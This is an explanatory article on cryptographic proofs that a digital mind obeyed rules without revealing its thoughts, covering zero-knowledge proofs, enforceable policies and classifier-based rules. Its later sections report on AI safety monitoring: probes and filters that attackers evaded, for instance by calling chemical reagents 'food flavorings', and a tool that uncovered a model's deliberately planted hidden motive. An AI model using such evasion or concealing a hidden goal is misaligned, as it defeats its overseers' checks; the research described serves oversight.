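# Cryptographic proofs that a digital mind's computation obeys rules without revealing its content

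## What would a digital person prove, and how can a proof hide its content?

A digital person is a mind that has a person's moral standing and runs as software. It might be a brain emulation, meaning a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to think as that brain did, or a sufficiently advanced AI. Because the mind is software, its thinking can leave a step-by-step record that someone could check against a rule. A compliance proof would let a digital person convince an overseer, the body that sets the rules, that its processing followed them, without revealing anything else about the processing.

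The idea combines two fields of cryptography. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement is true without revealing why. Verifiable computing lets a weak computer confirm that a strong one did its work correctly. No compliance regime of this kind exists, and the working examples involve ordinary programs and current AI models. South (2025), in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, used zero-knowledge proofs to make checkable claims about a model's performance and fairness while keeping its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) hidden. Applying the method to a digital mind is speculative, though the mathematics is the same.

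*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that protective rules may have to cover harms that occur entirely within private thought, because an AI might create conscious beings inside its own mind and abuse them there, which the paper calls "mind crime". It also argues that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned computers, because someone could create, imprison or murder a mind inside one and nobody outside would notice.

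The simplest way to enforce such rules is to read everything, but an overseer with the full record would learn the person's memories, attachments, passwords and half-formed opinions just to settle one narrow question. A bare promise exposes nothing, but a guilty mind can make the same promise as an innocent one. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that has full access, reports whether criminal activity is taking place, and then discards its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be open for all parties to examine. The person would still have to trust that the machine ran that code, and that nobody copied the record while the inspector had it open. A zero-knowledge proof requires no inspector, and the record never leaves the person's own hardware.

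Three example rules show how much the difficulty varies:

- The listed-program rule: never run a program on a given list.
- The resource rule: never spend more than a set amount of computation on training another mind.
- The content rule: never design a weapon able to kill thousands.

Checking a program against a list is mechanical, and so is adding up computation once someone has defined what counts as training. But the content rule depends on what a train of thought means, and it is far from obvious that any formula captures that.

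### The claim in full

A compliance proof starts from the execution trace, the full step-by-step record of a computation's internal states. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023), a survey of the field, describes the standard form for an ordinary computer. For each step, the trace lists the position in the program, the contents of the processor's few registers, and any memory location that the step read or wrote, along with the value. A trace is genuine if each entry follows from the one before it by the rules of the machine and each read from memory returns the value last written there.

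For a digital person, the program would be the fixed procedure that moves the mind from one moment to the next. Memories, moods and the strengths of connections between simulated neurons would be the data it works on. The mind could therefore learn and change its opinions without changing its program.

Before proving anything, the person publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so that nobody can change the data later. A common way to make a commitment is with a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short output. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The person hashes the trace together with a long random number and publishes the result. Without the random number, an overseer who suspected a particular short trace could hash the guess and compare the result with the commitment.

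The rule itself takes the form of a predicate, a formal test that returns yes or no on a trace. Write c for the public commitment to the trace, d for a public commitment to the mind's program, and φ for the predicate. The person then claims:

There is a secret trace T such that T matches c, T is a correct run of the program committed in d, and φ(T) = yes.

T must match c so that the person can't prove something about a trace invented for the proof. T must also follow the program, or the person could commit to a made-up sequence of states that obeys the rule but that no mind ever passed through. The predicate expresses the rule itself. The claim covers a trace of fixed length, so the method has to be extended for a mind that never stops. The claim also doesn't cover any computation that the person ran elsewhere and left out of the commitment.

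In cryptography, the witness is the secret data that makes such a statement true. Here it consists of the trace, the program, and the random numbers used in the two commitments. The person, who makes the proof, is called the prover, and the overseer, who checks it, is called the verifier.

The overseer needs proof that the person knows an obedient trace matching c, not just that one exists. A hash is much shorter than a trace, so many traces share any given hash, and an obedient trace matching c may well exist even when the real one broke the rule. Thaler makes the same point about passwords. When a hash function reaches every possible output, some password always matches a published hash, so only knowledge of a matching password identifies its owner. Since nobody can feasibly find a second trace with the same hash, a person who knows an obedient trace matching c must have committed to that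 trace.

### What the proof has to guarantee

A proof system for this claim needs completeness, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. It also needs soundness, meaning that a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Many practical systems, called arguments, offer a slightly weaker kind of soundness. Convincing "proofs" of false statements exist, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing.

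Secrecy is harder to define. The definition goes back to *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989), first published as a conference paper in 1985. They proposed that the verifier learns nothing from a conversation if it could have produced the same conversation alone. Formally, there must be an efficient program, the simulator, that receives only the statement being proved and writes exchanges that look just like real ones. To make "look just like" precise, Goldwasser and colleagues imagined a judge who receives samples of either real or simulated exchanges and has to say which they are. The proof is zero-knowledge if the judge can do essentially no better than guess. In the strictest version the judge has unlimited time, while the version most used in practice limits the judge to a feasible amount of computing.

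A game with graphs shows how a simulator works. A graph is a set of points joined by lines, and two graphs count as the same if relabelling the points of one produces the other. A prover claims that two graphs are different. The verifier secretly picks one, shuffles its labels, sends it to the prover and asks which graph it was. If the graphs differ, a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled graph could have come from either, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. A lying prover has about a one in a million chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row. The answers contain nothing new to the verifier, which already knew which graph it picked each time, so it could have written the whole exchange itself.

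That reasoning assumes that the verifier follows the protocol. Thaler points out that a verifier could cheat by sending a third graph that it knows matches one of the two. If it cannot work out which one, the prover's reply tells it. The full definition therefore requires a simulator for every feasible verifier strategy, and the graph game meets it only if the verifier must first prove that it knows the answer to its own question. An overseer curious about a digital person's mind has good reason to try such tricks, so compliance proofs would need to meet the full definition.

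Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. These are the statements that have a witness of reasonable length that a computer can check quickly. The compliance claim is in NP whenever its predicate is quick to evaluate, since anyone holding the trace could check it directly. They had a similar use in mind, a protocol in which parties who distrust each other each prove that their messages came from their "predetermined local program" without revealing their secrets. A compliance proof applies the same requirement to a party's whole computation rather than just its messages.

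Verifiable computing addresses a different problem, which is how to check a computation without redoing it. A business that sends its data to a cloud provider, for example, wants to know that the answer it gets back is right. Theorists showed in the 1980s and early 1990s that a machine as weak as a phone could in principle check a supercomputer's work, but for years the result was impractical. Thaler estimates that a naive implementation would have taken the prover trillions of years even for a very short computation. In the decade before his survey, the methods became efficient enough for real systems. An overseer would need what both fields offer, since a mind's trace is private and also much too long to recheck.

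### How a rule becomes arithmetic

Proof systems of this kind work on equations between whole numbers, usually modulo a prime, meaning that only the remainder after division by that prime counts. In a toy version of the listed-program rule, the prime is 101, each program has a number, and programs 3 and 5 are forbidden. If v is the number of the program the mind ran at some step, the person must show that v is neither 3 nor 5 without disclosing v.

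It does so by supplying another secret number, u, that satisfies

u(v − 3)(v − 5) = 1 (modulo 101).

If v = 10, the product (v − 3)(v − 5) is 7 × 5 = 35, and u = 26 works because 35 × 26 = 910 = 9 × 101 + 1. If v is 3 or 5, the product is zero, and zero times anything is zero, so no u exists. For every other v some u exists, because every nonzero number has an inverse modulo a prime. The modulus must be prime for this to hold. Modulo 100, the permitted program 7 would give the product 4 × 2 = 8, which has no inverse, so an innocent person could not complete the proof.

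The number u is part of the witness and is included only to make checking easier. Thaler uses the same trick for division. Computing an inverse with only additions and multiplications takes many operations, but checking a supplied inverse takes one multiplication. Each extra program on the forbidden list adds one factor.

Proving that a quantity stays within a limit requires another technique. Suppose the resource rule allows 15 units of computation and a counter t in the trace records the amount used. The person supplies four secret numbers, each satisfying b² − b = 0, which only 0 and 1 solve. Read together as a four-digit binary number, they must equal 15 − t. If t = 9, the difference is 6, or 0110 in binary, and the proof succeeds. If t = 17, the difference is −2, which is 99 modulo 101, and the proof fails because four binary digits can represent at most 15. The steps of the mind's own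 program become equations in much the same way. Additions and multiplications translate directly, while comparisons and logical operations use binary digits.

### Checking a whole trace at one point

A trace of a billion steps produces billions of equations, and a person who broke the listed-program rule once has to hide only one failing equation. Checking steps at random would rarely find it, because a single check has a one-in-a-billion chance of landing on the bad step.

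Encoding the records as polynomials spreads the error out. Thaler gives a small example modulo 11, in which the record (2, 1, 1) becomes the polynomial 2 + x + x² and the record (2, 1, 0) becomes 2 + x. The records differ in only one of three entries, but the polynomials differ by x², which is zero only at x = 0, so they disagree at ten of the eleven possible values of x. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, which has at most d roots. Evaluating both polynomials at a random point will therefore almost always tell them apart, provided the prime modulus is much larger than d.

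Here is how that catches a false trace. Number the steps 1 to n. Let V be a polynomial whose value at each step i is the program number v for that step, and let U do the same for the helper numbers u. The rule held at every step exactly when the expression

U(x)(V(x) − 3)(V(x) − 5) − 1

is zero at x = 1, 2, …, n. By ordinary algebra, that happens exactly when the expression equals Z(x)Q(x), where Z(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − n) and Q is some other polynomial. The person commits to U, V and Q. Only then does the overseer choose a random number r and ask for the values of the three polynomials at r, with evidence that they agree with the commitments. The overseer puts them into the equation and sees whether the two sides match. (Practical systems label the steps in a way that makes Z(r) quick to compute.)

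If the mind ran program 3 even once, no choice of Q makes the two sides the same polynomial. Both sides have degree at most about 3n, so they agree on at most about 3n values of r. With a billion steps and a prime near 2^128, the false trace passes the check with a probability below one in 10^29. The prime 101 is suitable only for illustration, because 3n exceeds it after a few dozen steps, and the two sides could then agree at every r.

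The values at r could leak something about the trace, so the person first disguises them by adding a random multiple of Z to U and another to V. Since Z is zero at every step from 1 to n, the recorded values do not change, but U(r) and V(r) become random numbers for any other r. The overseer may not choose a step number as r, because V(r) would then be an actual entry of the trace.

A simulator for this exchange first picks r, then writes down two random numbers as U(r) and V(r) and solves the equation for Q(r). If the commitments and the accompanying evidence also hide their contents, the result looks like a real exchange, though the simulator never saw a trace. A guilty person can't use the same method because they must commit to their polynomials before learning r. Someone who knew r in advance could easily prepare false polynomials that match at that one point.

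### Removing the conversation

The protocol as described requires the overseer to be present to supply a fresh challenge r for every proof. In *How To Prove Yourself*, Fiat and Shamir (1987) introduced a technique that removes this requirement by having the prover compute the challenge itself, as a hash of the messages it would have sent.

In the Fiat-Shamir method, r is the hash of the statement together with the commitments to U, V and Q. Changing any of these polynomials changes its commitment, which changes r unpredictably, so the prover again has to commit before it learns the challenge. Thaler explains this design by showing why two simpler ones fail. If the prover draws r itself, it doesn't have to draw fairly. If r is the hash of something fixed, such as the round number, it looks random, but the prover knows it beforehand and can build false polynomials around it.

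A dishonest prover can now make repeated attempts in private, altering the commitments until a favourable r comes up. The chance of success per attempt therefore has to be far smaller than in a live exchange, where an overseer would stop listening after a few failures. Thaler reports that the usual recommendation is at least 100 or 128 bits of security, which means that a forger would need about 2^100 or 2^128 steps. The formal argument for the method also treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real function is. Some deployed systems allowed forgeries because they left the statement being proved out of the hash.

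A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a proof that is short, quick to check and requires no interaction between the prover and the checker. The record of a live exchange convinces only the overseer who chose the challenges, because anyone else may suspect that the two parties arranged them beforehand. A SNARK convinces anyone who checks it, so a digital person could use one proof for several overseers, or for a court years later, without answering questions again.

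## Which rules can be checked on a record of execution?

The compliance claim needs a predicate that returns yes or no on a trace. Computer scientists have long studied the closely related question of which rules a mechanism can enforce on an ordinary program by observing only its steps. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, answered it for monitors that check each step of a running program and can intervene only by halting the program when its next step would break the rule. Firewalls and most operating system protections are monitors of this kind.

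### Safety and liveness

Such a monitor has the steps taken so far, but no information about later steps or other possible runs of the program. Schneider showed that it can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. First, whether a run obeys the rule must depend on that run alone. Second, once a run breaks the rule, no continuation can bring it back into compliance, since the program might stop at any moment and leave the bad beginning as the whole run. Third, every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps, because otherwise the monitor would never have a point at which to act.

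Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens. Formally, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so within a finite number of steps, after which no continuation can make the run obey the rule.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning has some continuation that obeys the rule. "Eventually answer every message from the overseer" is a liveness property. However long a message has gone unanswered, an answer could still come, so no finite record can show a breach. Adding a deadline of a million steps turns the rule into a safety property, because the record shows a breach if a message is still unanswered when its deadline passes. As Clarkson and Schneider recount in *Hyperproperties* (2009), every rule about individual runs combines one safety property and one liveness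 property.

A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. Halting the program doesn't stop the clock, so the violation happens anyway. Halting does prevent the violation if the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds.

### An automaton for the listed-program rule

Schneider writes safety properties as security automata. An automaton of this kind has a set of states and moves between them as it reads the program's steps. If it has no move for some step, it rejects the run. With programs 3 and 5 on the forbidden list, the listed-program rule needs only one state:

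```
              runs neither program 3 nor program 5
                    +-----------+
                    |           |
                    v           |
   start ------> [ clear ] -----+
                    |
                    |  runs program 3 or program 5
                    v
              no next state: reject the run
```

One state is enough because the past never matters. Schneider's own example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, needs two, so that the automaton can keep track of whether a file has been read. Suppose similarly that a person may run program 5 only until they have run program 3. The automaton's state then becomes one more column of the trace, a number s that starts at 0 and changes to 1 when program 3 runs. Let a be 1 at steps that run program 3 and 0 elsewhere, and let b do the same for program 5. The rule holds if every step satisfies

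next s = s + (1 − s)a and s × b = 0.

A proof system can check equations like these across a whole trace. The resource rule works the same way, with a running total as the state, so a limit of 15 units needs 16 states. An overseer with several rules can write a separate automaton for each, since a run obeys them all exactly when every automaton accepts it.

An automaton can check a rule only as reliably as its tests identify the relevant steps. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways of sending a message, some of them well hidden, and that whoever writes the rule has to find them all. The test for "runs program 3" has the same weakness, most obviously when someone rewrites program 3 as an equivalent program that is not on the list.

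### Monitors with more power than halting

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) considers monitors that can do more than stop a program. A suppression automaton can also skip individual actions, an insertion automaton can add them, and an edit automaton can do both. The paper proposes that any such monitor's output must obey the rule, and that a run that already obeys the rule must keep its meaning.

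In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), the same three researchers worked out what these monitors can enforce on programs that may run forever. A monitor that can only halt the program, and must leave runs that follow the rules unchanged, can enforce exactly the safety properties that a computer can test on finite runs and that a program satisfies by doing nothing.

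An edit automaton can go further by holding actions back. It lets the program carry on as if the actions had happened, and releases them once the whole sequence turns out to be legal. This enforces every testable "renewal property" that a program satisfies by doing nothing. In a renewal property, an infinite run is legal exactly when it has infinitely many legal beginnings. All safety properties qualify, and so do some liveness properties, such as a requirement that any program that does anything must eventually run an audit. (Edit automata can also handle an odd case in which only one legal continuation remains and the monitor can compute it.)

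The rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens is not a renewal property. A program could open a second resource before closing the first, a third before closing the second, and so on forever. It would eventually close each one, but after the start at least one would always be open, so the monitor could never safely release the actions.

A monitor that holds actions back must also be able to fake their results. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a monitor that can't pretend to have sent an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether the email should have gone out. The problem is more basic for rules about thought. If a rule forbids a computation itself, such as a mind's abuse of beings it has created in its imagination, then withholding the result after running the computation is too late. The monitor would have to block the step before it ran, which would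 leave the mind with no result to think with.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) found that Schneider's conditions were slightly too loose. When a computer must also be able to test finite runs, the conditions describe the "co-recursively enumerable" properties. For these, a search through a program's possible runs will expose a disobedient program in finite time, but may go on forever if the program is obedient. No monitor can enforce some of these rules, because the breach can be detected only after it is too late to prevent it. In the paper's example, a program declares that it has finished with a shared resource, and a service gives the resource to someone else. If the first program then uses the resource again, its declaration was false, but the service has already acted on it. An overseer who had to act at once on a digital person's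 promise never to run a certain program again would face the same difficulty.

Hamlen and colleagues also studied rewriting a program before it runs. Suppose a program must behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file did not exist. No monitor can enforce this rule, but a rewriter can, by changing the program so that its directory listings omit the file. The rewriter doesn't need to determine whether the original program would have reacted to the file. The set of rules that rewriting can enforce matches no class in the standard hierarchy of undecidable problems, and there are some rules that rewriting cannot enforce either. For a digital person, rewriting the program could mean altering the person.

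### Rules that compare runs

The secret-file rule compares what a program does with what it would have done in other circumstances. Clarkson and Schneider call such rules hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each described by all the runs it could have.

Their main example is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what outsiders observe. Suppose a digital person learns a client's secret and later declines to buy some shares. The trace contains the secret and the refusal, but the rule depends on whether the person would also have declined without the secret. A trace might show that the secret was never read after it was stored, and so had no effect, but forbidding any such read is a stricter rule than noninterference. Rules about averages can be hyperproperties too. For example,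 a limit on mean response time over all possible runs can hold even if a few runs are very slow.

Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if any violation can be shown with at most k finite runs. They proved that checking such a hyperproperty on one system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on k copies of the system running side by side. One strict form of the requirement that secrets not affect outputs is 2-safety, because a system violates it when two runs look the same to an outsider at the start but different later.

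A digital person could use this idea by running a second copy with a different secret and proving in zero knowledge that both copies produced the same outputs. The proof would cover only one alternative secret, so it wouldn't establish noninterference, which requires the same outputs for every possible secret. If the copy is also a person, they would consciously live through the second run.

### Waiting until the run is over

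A compliance proof about a finished trace has different limits from a monitor. The predicate it checks can be any property of a finite trace that a computer can decide, though in practice it also has to be quick to evaluate. The proof doesn't need to give a verdict at every step, so it can take later events into account. For example, a rule might let a person analyse someone's private messages only if that individual consents by the end of the month. A monitor can't determine at the time of the analysis whether consent will come. It could forbid the analysis or withhold the results, but a proof made at the end of the month can check whether consent was given.

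The problem of infinitely many open resources also disappears once every run has an end. Ligatti and colleagues note that every property is a renewal property on a system without infinite runs. A trace that stops after a billion steps either contains a closing step for each opening step or it doesn't. An overseer still has to choose when to check, because "eventually" has no finite test. Timed rules also become checkable if the clock readings in the trace are reliable, since the proof only has to establish that a delay occurred, not prevent it.

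Cryptographers have already built proofs about single runs of real programs. *Cheesecloth* (2023) lets someone prove that a public program has a security flaw without revealing the flaw. The secret witness is an input that triggers it. *Cheesecloth* turns the program, up to a fixed number of steps, into a circuit that some input satisfies exactly when the flaw exists. This proves that a bad run is possible, whereas a digital person would prove that their actual run was good, but both proofs concern one bounded run with secret contents.

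A proof produced after the run can't prevent a violation. A person who has already designed the weapon can't produce a valid proof that they didn't, but the design exists. The overseer sees only that the proof is missing, which could equally be because the person refused on principle or the record was damaged. The proof also gives no information about runs that didn't happen, so someone who would have run program 3 if a friend had asked can give the same proof as someone who would never have run it.

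Monitoring and proving can work together. Schneider describes prototypes that merge a security automaton into a program's own code, so that the program halts before a breach. If a digital person's program contained such a check, the check would prevent breaches, and a proof that the trace came from that program would show the overseer that the check had been running. The overseer would then need to know something about the program itself.

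### Proving a fact about the program

A proof about a program can cover every possible run of it, including runs that haven't happened yet. The main theoretical obstacle is Rice's theorem. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

A similar argument applies to the listed-program rule, although that rule concerns a program's steps rather than its output. For any program A whose code contains no call to a listed program, we can build a program B that runs A and then, if A finishes, runs program 3. B breaks the rule exactly when A finishes, so an algorithm that could tell whether any program will ever break the rule could also tell whether A finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve this problem, known as the halting problem. Hamlen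 and colleagues make the same connection for any guarantee that a program will never produce a prohibited event.

Despite the theorem, an overseer can check whether program 3 ran by reading a finite trace. Questions with a time limit, such as whether a program finishes within 100 steps, are also decidable. For other rules, an overseer can use a stricter test that accepts only programs it can show to be obedient. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of enforcing "eventually finishes" by accepting only programs that finish within 100 steps. This test wrongly rejects every program that finishes later. Although no algorithm works for all programs, a particular program may have a proof of obedience that its owner can supply.

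A finite trace is not enough, however, to check a rule that depends on something beyond the trace. Suppose the rule bans every program that would give the same outputs as program 3 on all possible inputs. Even if the trace contains the suspect program in full, no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. A predicate for the listed-program rule therefore has to test for particular code or some other recognisable feature.

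*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a way for a program's supplier to provide the proof. The recipient, who will run the program, publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that the program may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier marks the program with facts that hold at key points, such as the start of each pass through a loop. A fixed procedure turns the marked program into a logical formula that, if true, guarantees the program follows the policy. The supplier does the hard work of proving the formula, and the recipient recomputes the formula and checks the proof, which is quick. The program can then run any number of times without further checks.

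One of Necula's case studies is a short, hand-written machine-code program that adds up the numbers in a list. The key fact is that one register holds a valid list and another holds an integer at the start of every pass through the loop. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, the check will usually fail. If it still succeeds, the altered program is also safe.

Necula's method uses no cryptography, and the recipient sees the code. *Zero Knowledge Static Program Analysis* (Fang, Darais and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to prove the result of analysing a program while keeping its code secret. For a 2,000-line program, proving an analysis of the order in which its parts can run took 1,738 seconds. The proof was 128 bytes and took 1.4 milliseconds to check. With a different proof system, proving an analysis of where untrusted data can spread in a 12,800-line program took 406 seconds,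 but the proof was 282 kilobytes and took 66 seconds to check.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prove that every run of a secret system meets a public specification, including one with liveness properties. To show that a system never waits forever, the prover assigns each state a whole number that never rises from one step to the next and falls at every step spent waiting. Since the number can't fall below zero, the waiting must end. The numbers are public, and a badly chosen set could give the system away, but the proof that the system respects them reveals nothing more about it.

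Within a two-hour limit, the version that accepts any finite system handled about 4,000 states. Another version handled about 2 million, but only for systems built from simple commands with linear conditions on whole numbers. A 21-bit memory already has about 2 million possible states. The computation the second version needs depends on the number of commands and not directly on the number of states, so it might handle larger memories, but nobody has written a mind in that form.

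If a person's memories and opinions are data, then the program is general machinery for thinking, and some set of memories and inputs would probably lead it to almost any thought. An attempt to prove that the program could never break the rule, whatever its data, would usually fail because the claim is false. The method is more promising for a restriction built into the machinery, such as a single gate that every request to start a separate program must pass through.

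### Where the three rules fall

| Rule | Type of rule | Proof from a finished trace | Proof about the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed-program | Safety | Yes, if the list identifies programs by features the trace shows | Undecidable in general, but feasible for a built-in block |
| Resource | Safety, with a running total | Yes, once someone defines what counts as training | Undecidable in general, but feasible for a built-in cap |
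| Content | Depends on the definition of content | Only if a computer can apply the definition to the trace | Requires the definition to hold across every possible run |

Checking a single trace is not enough to enforce the resource rule if a person can make copies of themselves. Two copies with a shared limit of 15 units could each use 10, and neither trace alone would show a breach. A proof would have to add up the totals from both, which makes the rule a safety property again, but of one combined record. The overseer would also need some assurance that there was no third copy.

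Whether the content rule can be checked on a single trace depends on what counts as designing a weapon. If it means passing through some recognisable sequence of states, the rule is a safety property like the others, because later thoughts can't undo a completed design. But if an idea counts as a weapon design partly because of what the person would do with it under other circumstances, checking the rule requires comparing runs, and a single trace isn't enough.

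## How could a rule about the content of thought be made formal?

The rule "never design a weapon able to kill thousands" depends on what thoughts mean, but a trace contains only numbers. The other two example rules avoid this difficulty because a program's number and a running total of computation can both be entries in the trace. No entry corresponds to "weapon design". A simulated neuron firing with strength 0.7 could be part of a thought about nerve gas or a thought about dinner, depending on what the rest of the mind is doing and how experience has shaped the connections between its neurons.

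*Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) distinguishes the internal states of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, from the content those states carry. It calls an internal state a "vehicle" and argues that reading the state does not establish its content. Even plain words can need context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that its answer looked harmless to a filter that checked the answer without the question.

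To make a rule against thinking about weapon design provable, an overseer has to replace "weapon design" with something a computer can test. It could list forbidden programs and data, or limit the resources and modules a mind may use. It could train a classifier to recognise such thoughts from internal states. Or it could make the rule depend on the judgment of a person or another outside source.

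### Lists and limits

A list of forbidden data might include known blueprints, the genomes of dangerous viruses and programs for designing toxic molecules. The mind's program would hash every file it opened and record the hash in the trace. The predicate would compare each hash with the list, as it compares program numbers under the listed-program rule. This check is reliable only if designing a weapon requires some item the overseer already knows about, and that item arrives in a recognisable form. It would miss someone who worked out a design from ordinary chemistry, because they would not need to open a listed file.

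The overseer could instead list what is allowed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs that an AI model's additional training followed a committed list of data sources and licences and stayed within set quotas. The equivalent for a digital person would be a list of permitted reading.

Limits rest on a different assumption, that designing a weapon takes more of some resource than legitimate work does, or needs a part of the mind that other work doesn't. Capping the use of a separate chemistry simulator is easy because the simulator has a clear boundary, but chemical reasoning within the mind may not have one. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a division inside current models between a small set of internal representations that the model can report on and reason with deliberately, and a much larger volume of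 processing that runs automatically. If digital minds had a similar division, a rule could apply to deliberate thought alone, but it would still need a way to distinguish chemistry from other subjects, such as cooking.

Software can already turn simple rules into provable form. In *zkGen*, Lauinger, Ernstberger and Steinhorst present zkPolicy, a language for writing rules that compare whole numbers or strings of text, each marked secret or public. A typical rule is that a secret bank balance exceeds $10,000. Rules can also use "and", "or", conditions and loops. The zkGen compiler translates the rule into equations and adds the necessary cryptography, such as a check that the balance really came from the bank's website. In one test, 22 lines of policy replaced more than 950 lines of code. The compiler also reports an error if a rule might leak a secret, for example by requiring a secret value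 to equal a public one. But zkPolicy has no formal definition yet, and without one nobody can prove that the compiled equations match the rule as written.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) introduces ZKMLOps, a framework for running audits of AI systems rather than a language for writing rules. In its main example, a bank proves that an approved model produced a credit score from approved input data. A human auditor then decides whether that fact, along with other evidence, satisfies the law.

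Tools like these could handle the listed-program and resource rules once the relevant numbers were in the trace. They could also handle a rule such as "the danger score never exceeds 10", but something else would have to produce the score.

### A classifier as a predicate

A rule about the content of thought could be made formal with a classifier that reads the mind's internal states. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results. Its makers train the weights on labelled examples so that the total tends to be high for one kind and low for the other.

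A toy mind might have a state of just two numbers, scored by a probe with weights of 3 and −2 and a limit of 10. The state (4, 3) scores 12 − 6 = 6 and passes, while (6, 2) scores 18 − 4 = 14 and fails. The person can prove that a score is within the limit using the same binary-digit method as in the resource rule. A real probe would have thousands of weights and need more digits, but it would use the same arithmetic.

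The rule must also say how to combine scores from different moments. A limit on the average would let a person dilute a forbidden thought with many innocent ones. If one step scores 14 and ninety-nine score zero, the average is only 0.14. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, met this problem when harmful text made up a small part of a long prompt, and designed probes that use the highest scores instead. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes on averages over short windows, so that one stray high score would not get a whole conversation flagged. A predicate can use either method.

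The overseer would commit to the classifier before the trace began, and the person would have to prove that the test used the committed weights. Otherwise, either side could pick weights to suit an existing trace. ZKMLOps does something similar by hashing the model's weights together with the compiled equations and any lookup tables. Changing any of these changes the hash and invalidates earlier proofs. Hashing the weights would not carry over directly to a digital person's own mind, because its weights change as the person learns. Those weights belong in the trace, not in the commitment to the mind's program.

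Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the classifier's decimals must be rounded. Scaramuzza and colleagues put the resulting error at up to one part in a thousand with current tools. This is probably a minor problem, since *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that small numerical differences between runs did not harm probes reading a fixed prompt. Rounding could still push a score very close to the limit across it, so the rule should define the rounded calculation as the official one.

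Someone also has to decide what the classifier should look for, which can require a detailed policy. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier for AI systems whose written policy has 46 files, 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. The files on harmful content, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, also describe harmless cases near the boundary. However, a digital person would prove compliance with the classifier's trained weights, not the written policy, so wherever the two differ, the rule being enforced would differ from the one intended.

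### What current classifiers can read

Probes can already detect some dangerous subjects in language models. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the internal states of Gemini, Google's main language model. The best probes did about as well as asking a Gemini model to judge each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google now uses such probes in its products. The probes performed worse on inputs unlike their training data, and improvements to the probes did little against attackers who adapted to them.

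A system built by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic comes closer to the content rule. It checks conversations for assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The full system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of trying to get around it, testers found no single method that produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

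This is good evidence that a model's internal states carry usable information about dangerous subjects, but weaker evidence about private thought. Kramár and colleagues tested only the prompts that users sent, and Cunningham and colleagues trained on labels for whole conversations. In both cases someone could read the text and decide whether it was harmful. A classifier for a digital person's unspoken thoughts would need labelled recordings of minds designing weapons and of minds doing similar but legitimate work. Somebody would have to think the forbidden thoughts to produce the weapons recordings, or the overseer would have to train a probe on conversations and hope it also worked on thoughts.

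Having an idea in mind is also different from acting on it. A historian reading about nerve gas and a chemist designing it may both have states that represent nerve gas. As Cárdenas Piepereit notes, probes can detect information that a model does not use. Researchers can test for use with activation patching, in which they replace part of the internal state in one run with the same part from another and see how the output changes. This requires a second run, so a rule based on it would have to compare runs rather than test a single trace.

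Researchers have also begun translating models' internal states into text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about internal states. The trained models matched or beat earlier methods on tests that involved uncovering facts about a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses two modified copies of a model. One turns an internal state into a written explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In a test on a model deliberately given a hidden motive, investigators with this tool identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without it.

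The explanations are sometimes wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that never appeared in the conversation. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), more training does not reduce the rate of such verifiably false claims. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal is at fault. A sentence can identify a state while describing it falsely, much as a nickname can identify someone without being accurate.

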